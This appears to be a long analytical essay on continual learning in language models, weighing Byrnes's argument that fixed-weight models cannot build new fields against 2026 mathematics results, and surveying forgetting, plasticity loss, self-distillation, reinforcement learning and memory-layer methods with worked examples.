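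Byrnes's own examples of continual learning are the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games in 2013, and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself in 2017. Both started with random weights and had no expert to copy. An update rule kept changing the weights based on the results, and the programs played better the longer they ran. Byrnes believes the brain learns in broadly this way over a lifetime. He argues that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

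A model's weights can hold far more information than its context window. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), so a window of a million tokens holds at most about 17 million bits. A hundred billion weights of 16 bits each can hold up to 1.6 trillion bits, nearly 100,000 times as much. These are upper limits, and most of what a model stores in its weights is irrelevant to any one job. The window might well have room for what a clerk learns in a month, but not for a whole education.

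A database has no such limit. Suppose a user tells an assistant her favourite colour, and the assistant saves it in a database. It can name the colour a year later without any change to its weights, because they already contain the skill of looking things up. If it could do the same with a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, it seems arbitrary to deny that it is still learning. Byrnes replies that people may call this whatever they like, but it isn't the process he means.

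Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the term "continual learning" for another reason. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and his former student, he says "All learning is continual" and that nobody needed the adjective until recently. He sees a system that learns in a special phase and then stops as the exception.

The choice of word doesn't settle whether a database of a thousand textbooks would give the assistant the abilities of someone who had studied them. The database might come close for books on familiar subjects, because the weights already hold the concepts the books rely on. Byrnes's claim is about books whose concepts are missing from the weights.

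### Imitating a learner with fixed weights

Byrnes argues that pre-training, which teaches a model to imitate people's text, cannot also give it their ability to learn. For example, a transformer could be trained on the full record of a deep Q-network learning the game Breakout, from its first random moves to expert play a million steps later. The experimenter then freezes the transformer's weights and has it predict one move after another. The transformer might imitate a beginner or an expert well. To imitate the learning, it would have to work out how a million updates change the Q-network's weights, using only its temporary activity, because its own weights can't change.

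In theory an imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible computer program, would eventually find the deep Q-network's own program, including its update rule, and run it, but this would take unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform, and at best finds the one closest to that program. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what millions of updates lead to is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

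A few updates are a different matter. Suppose the prompt contains examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and the task is to find a list of weights w that predicts y as w · x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives

w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the exponential and the division in its formula computes the same sum, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. Von Oswald and colleagues worked this out in 2022. Further layers can perform further steps, so a network with a hundred layers might manage something like a hundred steps on a small problem. Byrnes accepts this, and allows that future models might reproduce what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute, but not what they could do in a century.

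Written reasoning lets a model go through its layers again for every token. Byrnes says that even 10,000 such passes would not change his argument. This seems too strong, because a model that can write can in principle carry out any algorithm in writing, including the deep Q-network's. But doing so would take too many tokens. Updating a million weights a million times takes at least 10¹² small calculations, and a model that wrote one of them per token would fill a million-token window a million times. A model that can run programs can avoid writing out the calculations by training a second network, but the knowledge is then still stored in weights, in the second network rather than the model itself.

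Byrnes also applies the argument to people. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory. But it can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would generalise to someone who spends years developing a field that isn't in the training data.

### Algorithm distillation

Research on algorithm distillation seems to contradict this. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues recorded reinforcement-learning agents as they learned many related tasks, and trained a transformer to predict each action from everything the agent had done before, over many attempts. If hₜ₋₁ is that history, oₜ the current observation and aₜ the agent's action, the training minimises

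−Σₜ ln p(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each history is long enough to show the agent improving, so the transformer has to learn something about how the agent improves in order to predict its later actions. When the researchers gave the transformer new tasks and kept its weights fixed, it also improved by trial and error.

Byrnes has read three papers from this field and thinks the central idea doesn't really work and the papers oversell their results. The tasks were small and closely related, which is one reason for caution. In one, the agent has to find a hidden goal in a dark room. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn what its moves do, that reaching a certain place earns a reward, and where that place is. The transformer has already trained on many such rooms, so it only needs to search for the goal and then return to it. That would be inference over known tasks, as Xie and colleagues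 describe it, and its scores would rise just as they would if it had learned to learn.

The regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues are better evidence against Byrnes, because their networks learned a general method, ridge regression. Fixed weights can therefore contain a learning algorithm. But this algorithm only learns lists of eight numbers, a much simpler task than learning a profession.

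Byrnes extends his claim to models trained with rewards. He thinks no outer training process can put a second learning algorithm of the size he has in mind into fixed weights. Comparing candidate algorithms requires running each one for a long time, so researchers normally use such searches only to adjust a few settings. He estimates that even the ambitious searches choose among possibilities that about 100 bits could describe, which is tiny compared with the code of a real learning algorithm. He also tells people who regard in-context learning as approximately Bayesian that more context would not help, because the right hypothesis is far outside the set the network can represent and so has a prior of zero.

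### The sealed data centre and the unknown textbook

Byrnes illustrates the consequences with two thought experiments. In the first, someone seals off a data centre containing what Dario Amodei has called a country of geniuses, gives the geniuses a virtual world to live in, and opens the data centre after the equivalent of 100 years. Real geniuses would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy by then, but Byrnes doesn't believe that language models with fixed weights would, however long their context windows.

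Byrnes gives his reason in the second thought experiment, where a model's context window contains a textbook on a whole science wildly unlike anything in its training data, but its weights stay the same. He is sure that the model could not understand, criticise or build on the science. He thinks a model can use a set of connected concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, from many examples in the training data of people using them properly. If the sealed models did start a new science, their notes on it would soon become a textbook of this kind.

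The evidence on whether models can learn something new from context is mixed. The small networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues failed to fit a wave with a slope even when the prompt included points from it. GPT-6 Astra did learn games that nobody had explained to it, but their designers had built them from ordinary things such as mazes, containers and paint. A more direct test would be to train a large model only on text from before 1900 and then give it a modern textbook on quantum mechanics. Success would show that Byrnes is wrong about the textbook, but failure might only mean that a model trained on so little text is bad at learning from any book.

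Some new concepts have been easy to explain but very hard to find. *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an August 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the examples of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry. Ord thinks someone could have explained their key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. The explanation would fit easily into a context window. If most new fields are like this, the textbook may be less of an obstacle than Byrnes expects, and thinking of the idea may be a greater one. But Euclid had spent much of his life on geometry, and even he would have needed a lot of practice with the new ideas before he could do much with them.

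Human science also accumulates largely in writing. Physicists do not have to rediscover Newton's results because somebody wrote them down. Byrnes could fairly answer that each generation studies for years before it can add anything, and that this study changes people's brains. But that shows only that people need training to use the written record. It remains unclear how much more training a model needs if its weights have already been trained on most of that record.

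The sealed country would also need some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. The deep Q-network had a game score and AlphaZero had wins and losses, but a new school of philosophy has no such signal, and without one it is hard to know which changes to the weights would be improvements. Some AI systems check their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Byrnes makes the related point that people did mathematics long before they had such a checker.

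Byrnes doesn't expect weight updates to overcome language models' limits either. He would count it as real continual learning if a group of models came up with useful concepts and then trained on their own output, but he thinks this wouldn't work. He therefore accepts something close to premise 3 and doubts premise 4, at least for this way of updating the models. His argument supports looking for a different kind of learner more than it supports updating current models.

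Another problem with the argument for continual learning is that a model can still understand a subject after it has stopped learning. Suppose some method gave a model a deep understanding of a new science by changing its weights. An engineer could copy those weights and run the copy frozen, and it would understand the science just as well. Part of Byrnes's complaint may be that current training doesn't produce the right kind of understanding, in which case continuing the training would not fix the problem.

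### Short steps, each resting on the last

A second argument for continual learning is based on how people make discoveries and doesn't depend on assumptions about transformers. People, too, are bad at reaching ideas far from what they already know in a single step. They get there through a series of short analogies, as the man in Gentner's example went from a hose to a train to a general principle about flow. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a learner that forgets every result can never get more than one step beyond what it knew at the start.

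This would explain why several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time. A solution may need five ideas. While two are missing, a group has to invent both and see how all five fit together, which hardly anyone manages. Once someone publishes the fourth, many groups can find the fifth.

Keeping results greatly reduces the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose five ideas are missing and each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of producing any particular one. A learner that looks for one idea at a time and keeps what it finds needs 5 × 10 = 50 attempts on average. If it forgot everything after each attempt, it would have to find all five ideas in the same attempt, which would take 10⁵ = 100,000 attempts on average.

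The learner in this example could have kept its ideas in a notebook, so the argument shows that it needs to store them, but not that it must store them in its weights. That conclusion requires a further assumption, that a learner can build on an idea only when it can use that idea without effort. This is plausible for people, who can keep only a few things in mind at once. A model with a million tokens in its context is less restricted, although Lampinen and colleagues found that their model did worse with longer prompts.

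The argument seemed to imply a limit on models with fixed weights. The best human examples of combining known ideas take months. If a person makes many small gains in those months, and each one changes them, then a model that can't change in this way should not be able to do the same.

### A world too large to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, hold that no model can be finished before release. They call this the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's summary, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations have to be updated continuously. This gives a more fundamental reason for premise 1, because a model too small to represent the world would keep meeting new situations even if the world did not change.

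For example, suppose an assistant can store only one number, the daily price of hiring a scaffold, which is £10 in one town and £20 in another. The best fixed guess is £15, which is always wrong by £5, so its average squared error is 25. An assistant that always stores the last price it saw is wrong by £10 on the first job in a new town and right on every later one. If it does twenty jobs before each move, its average squared error is 100/20 = 5. Room for a second number would solve this case, but the same problem would return with a third town where the price was different.

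The stored price has to change, but it could be a line in a file. The big world hypothesis is therefore a reason to think that learning has to continue after release, but it has little bearing on where the results should be stored. Sutton and Javed want them in the weights. They are aiming for a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". They also think training on synthetic data is a big mistake, which fits the hypothesis, since the programs that generate such data are much simpler than the world.

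### Keeping what one learns and generalising from it

According to Transformer, Sutskever agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. But Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people, which he described to Patel as "a very fundamental thing", is about a different property from continual learning. A searchable list of a firm's invoices keeps growing and loses nothing, but it doesn't generalise. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may reason well about a new problem and forget it an hour later. The classical aim of continual learning that Hou and colleagues give is a low total error on tasks 1 to k, which doesn't include performance on a new task, k + 1.

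A model could thus learn continually and still be a poor colleague. If the scaffolding firm's assistant needed 2,000 invoices to learn that billing starts on the dismantling date, and the firm sent 40 a week, learning the rule would take 50 weeks, while a human clerk could learn it from one remark. To match the clerk, the assistant would have to learn from far fewer examples, and being able to keep changing its weights doesn't make that possible.

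Frequent updates may amount to little more than extra data. A model that trains every night on the firm's records goes through much the same procedure as in pre-training, with slightly more text. If that procedure generalises badly from trillions of tokens, a few million more are unlikely to improve it. The firm would still benefit because its habits would no longer be new to the model, but the model would handle whatever the records left out no better than before.

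People who expect more from continual learning often point to long tasks. A person who can't do something in four hours may well manage it in forty-eight because she learns from each failure, while the models of 2025 tended to stop making progress. Some concluded that the models needed lasting changes to their weights. Others replied that the models had a record of their failures but learned too little from it, so they needed to learn better, though not necessarily through continual learning. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 give the second view some support, since the scores rose steeply without any changes to the models' weights during the games.

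### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test than short games, because experts have worked on some of them for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 such problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. On average, each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis together with internal Claude models on 20 November.

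If the model's weights stayed fixed during OpenAI's runs, as they do in ordinary use, the results are strong evidence against the limit that the stepwise argument seemed to imply. An agent completed in hours work that people had attempted for years without success. It could apparently keep everything it needed from one step to the next in the record of a single run.

The results also include distant analogies of the kind that Gick and Holyoak's students rarely found without a hint. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up) with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how changing systems behave in the long run). He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that in his view "could not be farther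 apart". The model had to recognise that the trick applied to both problems. It can start from almost any published method, so it may need fewer steps than a person who knows only a few fields.

This success was limited, since OpenAI had nothing to release for about nine in ten of the problems. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), which suggests that the model's success was not mainly on problems where it could search for a counterexample.

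Mathematics also changed Patel's view of how soon very capable AI will arrive. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, it was pointless to train so many separate skills into them beforehand, and if they would not, artificial general intelligence was not imminent. He thought at the time that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

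Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why models with such wide knowledge didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. They were now doing so in mathematics, and he expected the same in AI research, where much of the work consists of well-defined problems. A laboratory mainly needs to know that a new training method works, and can do without a theory of why.

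Patel can make this new forecast without giving up his earlier claim, because models that can't learn on the job might still do the research that leads to models that can. But the December 2025 dilemma would then no longer be a reason to expect a long wait, since that ability could arrive quickly once models do most of the research.

### Solving old problems and building new fields

Most of this is compatible with Byrnes's claim, which is about concepts absent from the training data. OpenAI's problems came from existing mathematics, so the model's weights presumably contained the definitions, the standard methods and much of the literature. Ord made a similar distinction before the autumn results, ranking asking the right questions above proving things, and opening new fields, such as probability theory in the seventeenth century, above both. One line of a journal can hold more different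 statements than there are particles in the visible universe, so even a prover that needed only a microsecond for each true statement would make no useful progress without a way to choose which ones to try.

Ord also quantifies how much a question contributes. If a proposition takes 100 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 99 of them, and the answer adds one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career as a mathematician. He found the theorem he considers his second best surprisingly easy to prove, and the proof took only a few pages once the preliminaries were right. Anyone who states a good open problem has already done part of that preparation, so solving the problem does not show that a model could have done that part itself.

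Patel replies to Ord that models solved a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours, without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good argument that problem-solving alone can have large effects, but it doesn't show that models can open new fields. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether they can ask good questions. He points out that nobody has a good benchmark for the skill, which also means that developers have no good reward for training it. Premise 4 has the same problem, because a model that changes its weights during use also needs a way to tell which of its new concepts are worth keeping.

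However, the line between solving an old problem and having a new idea isn't sharp. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas" and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. New fields may grow out of many ideas of this size. To count against Byrnes's argument, fixed-weight models would have to produce a long series of such ideas, with each model working from concepts that earlier models had invented and that were absent from all the models' training data.

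Mathematics is a favourable place to test whether fixed-weight models can build a new field using notes, because its results can be recorded reliably. As djbinder observes, the subject is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens a line, it would fill a million-token window 170 times. But a model can use an intermediate result after reading only its statement, because a computer has checked the proof. If fixed-weight models could not build a new field even with notes this reliable, Byrnes's position would be much stronger. Success in mathematics would be harder to generalise to the scaffolding firm, where no program can check a note about which foremen report their dates late.

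## What continual-learning methods achieve so far

According to premise 4, changing the weights during use gives a model what notes cannot. Byrnes doubts that this would work for language models. An older and more practical worry is that a network that keeps training will lose what it knew or become unable to learn anything more. Both problems now look less serious than they did. Researchers have found it harder to build a model that learns each new task more easily because of the earlier ones.

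### Why new training damages old abilities

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. A network stores everything in the same weights, so training on a new task can disturb what those weights did for an old one. Suppose that training on the old task has brought its error to a minimum, and that training on the new task then changes the weights by Δw. The old task's error rises by roughly

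½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where H is the curvature of the old error around its minimum. The damage is large if the weights move far, or if the error curves sharply in the direction they move. With a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², moving w from 3 to 5 adds 4 to the error. If the error is 0.1(w − 3)², the same move adds only 0.4.

Pre-training seems to leave the weights in a flatter region. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reviews work in which pre-trained networks forgot less than networks that started from random weights, apparently for this reason. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested the idea by pre-training small models with a method designed to find flat regions. These models forgot less than ordinary ones when both had learned a new task equally well, although they were no better at predicting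 text and sometimes slightly worse.

Larger models also usually forget less, perhaps because they can represent different tasks with less overlap. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) trained three related models, with 66, 110 and 336 million weights, on five sets of texts in turn, and the larger ones forgot less. With fifteen sets, however, pre-trained models forgot severely. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their pre-training progress during fine-tuning, while larger models kept more. Mixing in just 1% of the original training data reduced this forgetting.

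Andrew Lampinen, who led the studies of latent learning and of facts in nonsense words, points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. This is a good point, but a firm that updated its assistant every night would soon go through far more stages than any developer does.

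The evidence on model size is mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one to seven billion weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that larger models started with better general abilities but still lost a good deal of them when fine-tuned to high accuracy on science questions. Part of the disagreement may arise because a larger model knows more at the start, so it can lose more points than a smaller one and still score higher.

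Some apparent forgetting is also easy to reverse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, 2026) trained models on a series of classification tasks, then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into an answer. If the original training had replayed old examples or used distillation, this closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. After plain fine-tuning on one task at a time, it closed about three quarters. Most of the old knowledge was still in the network, but the final layer no longer used it properly. The main experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights. The repair also requires some old data, and an unrepaired model still gives wrong answers.

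### Losing the ability to learn

A network that remembers its old tasks perfectly may still lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of tasks. In each, the network had to tell pictures of two categories apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score on new ones meant the network was learning less well. Early on, networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

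The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that developers also use on language models. The experimenters changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. With constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and later collapsed, so the collapse did not require a changing task. Most of the network's units had become dormant and contributed almost nothing.

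Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step. Networks trained this way could still learn for as long as the experiments ran. A simple penalty on large weights also helped a lot. Loss of plasticity is therefore not inherent in neural networks.

The experimenters did not test language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. Lampinen thinks these models already have some protection against loss of plasticity, since their training usually includes weight decay and layer normalisation. Weight decay works much like the penalty on large weights, and layer normalisation keeps the activity in each layer within a standard range. But Dohare and colleagues found that popular normalisation methods made the loss of plasticity worse, so the two sources seem to disagree about normalisation. Lampinen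 also mentions researchers who blame the abrupt switches between tasks in such experiments and expect less loss of plasticity when tasks change gradually.

### Cumulative learning and the two transfer scores

Lampinen thinks the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Lampinen calls this cumulative learning and considers it the weakest point of current language models. They have trained on a huge number of tasks, but can't necessarily learn an entirely new domain as efficiently and reliably as that training would suggest. This is more a judgement than an experimental result. He also acknowledges that a model may not need continual learning for any particular achievement, since language models already seem to have produced new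 insights in mathematics without it.

Two scores help to separate keeping old abilities from gaining new ones. Suppose a model trains on K tasks in turn, and R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j after it has trained on task i, with R(0, j) for its accuracy before any of this training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines backward and forward transfer as

BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k from 1 to K − 1

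FWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k from 2 to K

Backward transfer is the model's final accuracy on each old task minus its accuracy just after learning that task, so a negative score means forgetting. Forward transfer is the model's accuracy on each task just before training on it minus its accuracy on that task before training on any of the tasks. A table with invented numbers illustrates both measures for three tasks.

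| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 60 | 33 | 50 |
| After task 2 | 52 | 55 | 54 |
| After task 3 | 50 | 45 | 70 |

BWT = [(50 − 60) + (45 − 55)] / 2 = −10

FWT = [(33 − 30) + (54 − 50)] / 2 = 3.5

The model's score on earlier tasks fell by an average of 10 points as it learned later ones. Its earlier training raised its score by 3.5 points on tasks it had not yet been trained on.

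Forward transfer is the score that bears on generalisation, because it concerns tasks the model has not trained on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, reports that plain fine-tuning on one task after another can beat lifelong-learning methods on forward transfer, even though it forgets more. Choosing a method only by how little it forgets could therefore lead to the wrong choice for a robot that keeps encountering new tasks.

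The forward score also has weaknesses. The 3 points on task 2 might come from learning the expected answer format. The score also doesn't measure speed of learning, so someone who knows nothing of a new subject on the first day but masters it in half the usual time would get no credit. The name is ambiguous too, because Kim and colleagues use it for the improvement from training on the task itself, R(k, k) − R(k − 1, k). That gives 19 for the same table, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

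### Self-distillation and online reinforcement learning

Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher to transfer something from the context window into the weights. For the scaffolding firm, it might work as follows.

1. The teacher copy receives a request for an invoice, along with a worked example that shows the firm's billing rule.
2. The student copy receives the request alone.
3. The training program compares the probabilities the two copies give to each possible answer.
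4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If x is the request, d the worked example and y a possible answer, one common measure of the difference is

Σ p(y | x, d) ln [p(y | x, d) / q(y | x)]

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's and the sum runs over the answers. Suppose there are only two dates to choose from, and the teacher gives the dismantling date a probability of 0.95 while the student gives it 0.10. The difference is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90), or about 1.99, and it falls to zero once the student also reaches 0.95. Afterwards the student can date invoices correctly without the example.

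Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model on text from other sources, including phrasing it would never produce. In self-distillation, the model generates the target itself, so training should change the weights less in ways unrelated to billing.

Online reinforcement learning also works with the model's own output. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model might write eight answers to the same question. A program gives each a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and converts the rewards into

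A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive value more probable and those with a negative value less probable. A further term limits how far the model's outputs can drift.

*RL's Razor* argues that forgetting depends on how far an update shifts the model's outputs, and that online reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it shifts them less. In a small image-recognition experiment, the training steps that shifted the outputs most were also the most likely to increase the error on the old task. But online reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. If the model samples eight answers to a question and all are wrong, every reward equals the mean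 and there is nothing to learn from.

### Eight methods on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, with the model's written reasoning switched off.

| Family | Method | What it carries to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GEPA | An instruction that a model rewrites after studying failures |
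| Prompts | ACE | A playbook of written tips |
| Supervised training | SFT | Weights trained on correct answers |
| Supervised training | SDFT | Weights trained by self-distillation |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | Weights trained on graded answers |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | Weights trained to prefer the model's better answers to its worse ones |
| Context compression | Cartridges | A small trained component that stands in for a set of documents |
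| Context compression | In-place TTT | Brief weight changes that reset between inputs |

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then answer questions about company finances, then answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of it during the biology stage, and ACE's performance also dropped. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's level on all three tasks. SDPO finished above that level on finance and biology. The two compression methods mostly stayed the same or got worse.

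GEPA's loss shows the danger of rewriting a single prompt for every job. It is weaker evidence against notes in general, because a firm could save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. None of the eight methods was a searchable store of separate notes.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and a control set of facts that had not. Scores ran from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, so learning new facts may have corrupted old ones. GRPO did best among the methods that train the weights, gaining 6.2 points in its best stage.

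Most of this damage disappeared in a cleaned-up version of the test. Many of the original Wikipedia edits had only changed formatting, and the scoring had treated nearly correct answers as completely wrong. On the cleaned-up test, SFT and SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor got worse on the unchanged ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. These gains are hard to interpret. Each stage had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing, and if the two sets don't overlap, the improvement must come from something other than memorising the tested facts, such as learning what kind of answer the test requires. A searchable copy of the current Wikipedia would probably have beaten every method.

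In the third test, the model read the annual reports of American companies and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on the reports for 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on years it had not yet trained on rose to about 62%, the study's best result on future data. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on future years. GRPO probably did so because share prices depend so much on luck that its rewards often reinforced bad reasoning.

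The 62% is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Each year had only 50 test reports, and few future years were left to test on towards the end, so chance could explain much of the rise. A model that had just learned to predict "up" more often would also do well in any year when most shares rose. SDFT's accuracy on the years it had trained on stayed near 50%, which is odd if it had found patterns that hold from year to year.

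The fourth test involved chains of actions in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. The researchers tried only two methods, each on a different model. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, and to 6.7% on ten-step chains, but it trained the model on stronger models' successful attempts, not on its own experience. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a million-token context window, but its success rate still fell from 47% on single email tasks to 7% on three-step chains.

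| Test | What did best | What did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects | SDFT | GEPA and ACE, which lost earlier gains |
| Changed facts, original version | GEPA on new facts, GRPO among methods that train the weights | SDFT, on unchanged facts |
| Changed facts, cleaned version | GRPO and SDPO | SFT and SDFT, which learned almost nothing |
| Company reports over six years | SDFT on future years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE |
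| Chains of web actions | Playbook and fine-tuning both beat no learning | No direct comparison |

The researchers conclude that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update, and that prompts alone are not enough in most cases. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends heavily on the choice of model, and the researchers warn that the ranking may change for larger models or ones that reason. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games by reasoning at length over a long record, which a small model with its reasoning switched off can hardly do. The methods that train the weights also got only about 16 updates per stage, so they might do better with more training.

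### Generated weight changes and memory layers

Self-distillation needs a training run for each new batch of material. Doc-to-LoRA (2026) replaces that run with a second network, which takes a document as input and produces a low-rank correction to the main model's weights. Doc-to-LoRA trains this second network in advance on many documents, until the corrected model answers questions about a document much as it would with the document in its context. After that, each new document needs only a single pass through the second network.

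This could make updates require little enough compute to do every day, but it shifts part of the problem to the second network, which also has fixed weights and can produce good corrections only for the kinds of document it has learned to handle. A manual for a new type of scaffold should be easy to convert. Byrnes's textbook on an unknown science might be as hard for the second network to convert as it would be for the main model to understand.

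The closest method in the July comparison is Cartridges, which also compresses documents into a small add-on but trains it separately for each batch. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write 8,192 questions and answers about the documents and trained the add-on on those. Cartridges scored an average of 0.8 points below the untrained model on the original changed-fact test. This is only indirect evidence about generated corrections, but it shows that a model can process an article this way and still fail to answer questions about what changed.

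Another approach builds a memory that changes its own weights into the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs by the same group at Google. The first, Titans, includes a small network M that stores associations. For each new piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, roughly a label and the content to file under it. If M already predicts v from k, it needs no change. If the prediction is poor, the text is surprising and M adjusts. Leaving out a momentum term, the update is

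M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

where η sets how fast M learns, α sets how fast it forgets and ∇ is the gradient with respect to M's weights. To take the simplest case, let M be a single number that stands for the daily hire price, currently £10, with k = 1, η = 0.25 and no forgetting. If the firm now charges £20, M moves to £15 after one invoice and £17.50 after two. Ordinary training beforehand teaches the model what to use as keys and values, and how quickly to learn and forget.

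After fine-tuning, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered across a million tokens. The second design, Hope, has layers that update at different speeds, so that the fast ones pick up new material and the slow ones retain lasting knowledge. The researchers also added such layers to an existing Llama model with eight billion weights and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its input. A model using ordinary in-context learning lost much of the first language after learning the second. The version with layers updating at three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

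The language experiment is the best evidence for premise 4 among these methods, because changing the weights preserved something that the context alone did not. But it involves only two languages and a fairly small model, and it does not show that knowing Manchu made Kalamang easier to learn. Updating weights for each user would also be expensive. A company now saves money by processing many users' requests together, which it can do because they all use the same weights. It would lose much of that saving if every user had a different set.

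### Notes and periodic retraining as a substitute

Companies already use a cheaper combination of written notes and regular model upgrades. The model keeps short notes in its context at all times and can look up longer documents. Every few months the developer releases a better model, which takes over the same notes. If the context window holds a million tokens, the day's work needs 400,000 and the model adds 5,000 tokens of notes a day, the notes will fill the remaining space in about 120 days. By then a new version may be available to condense them, and most of the detail can go into documents anyway.

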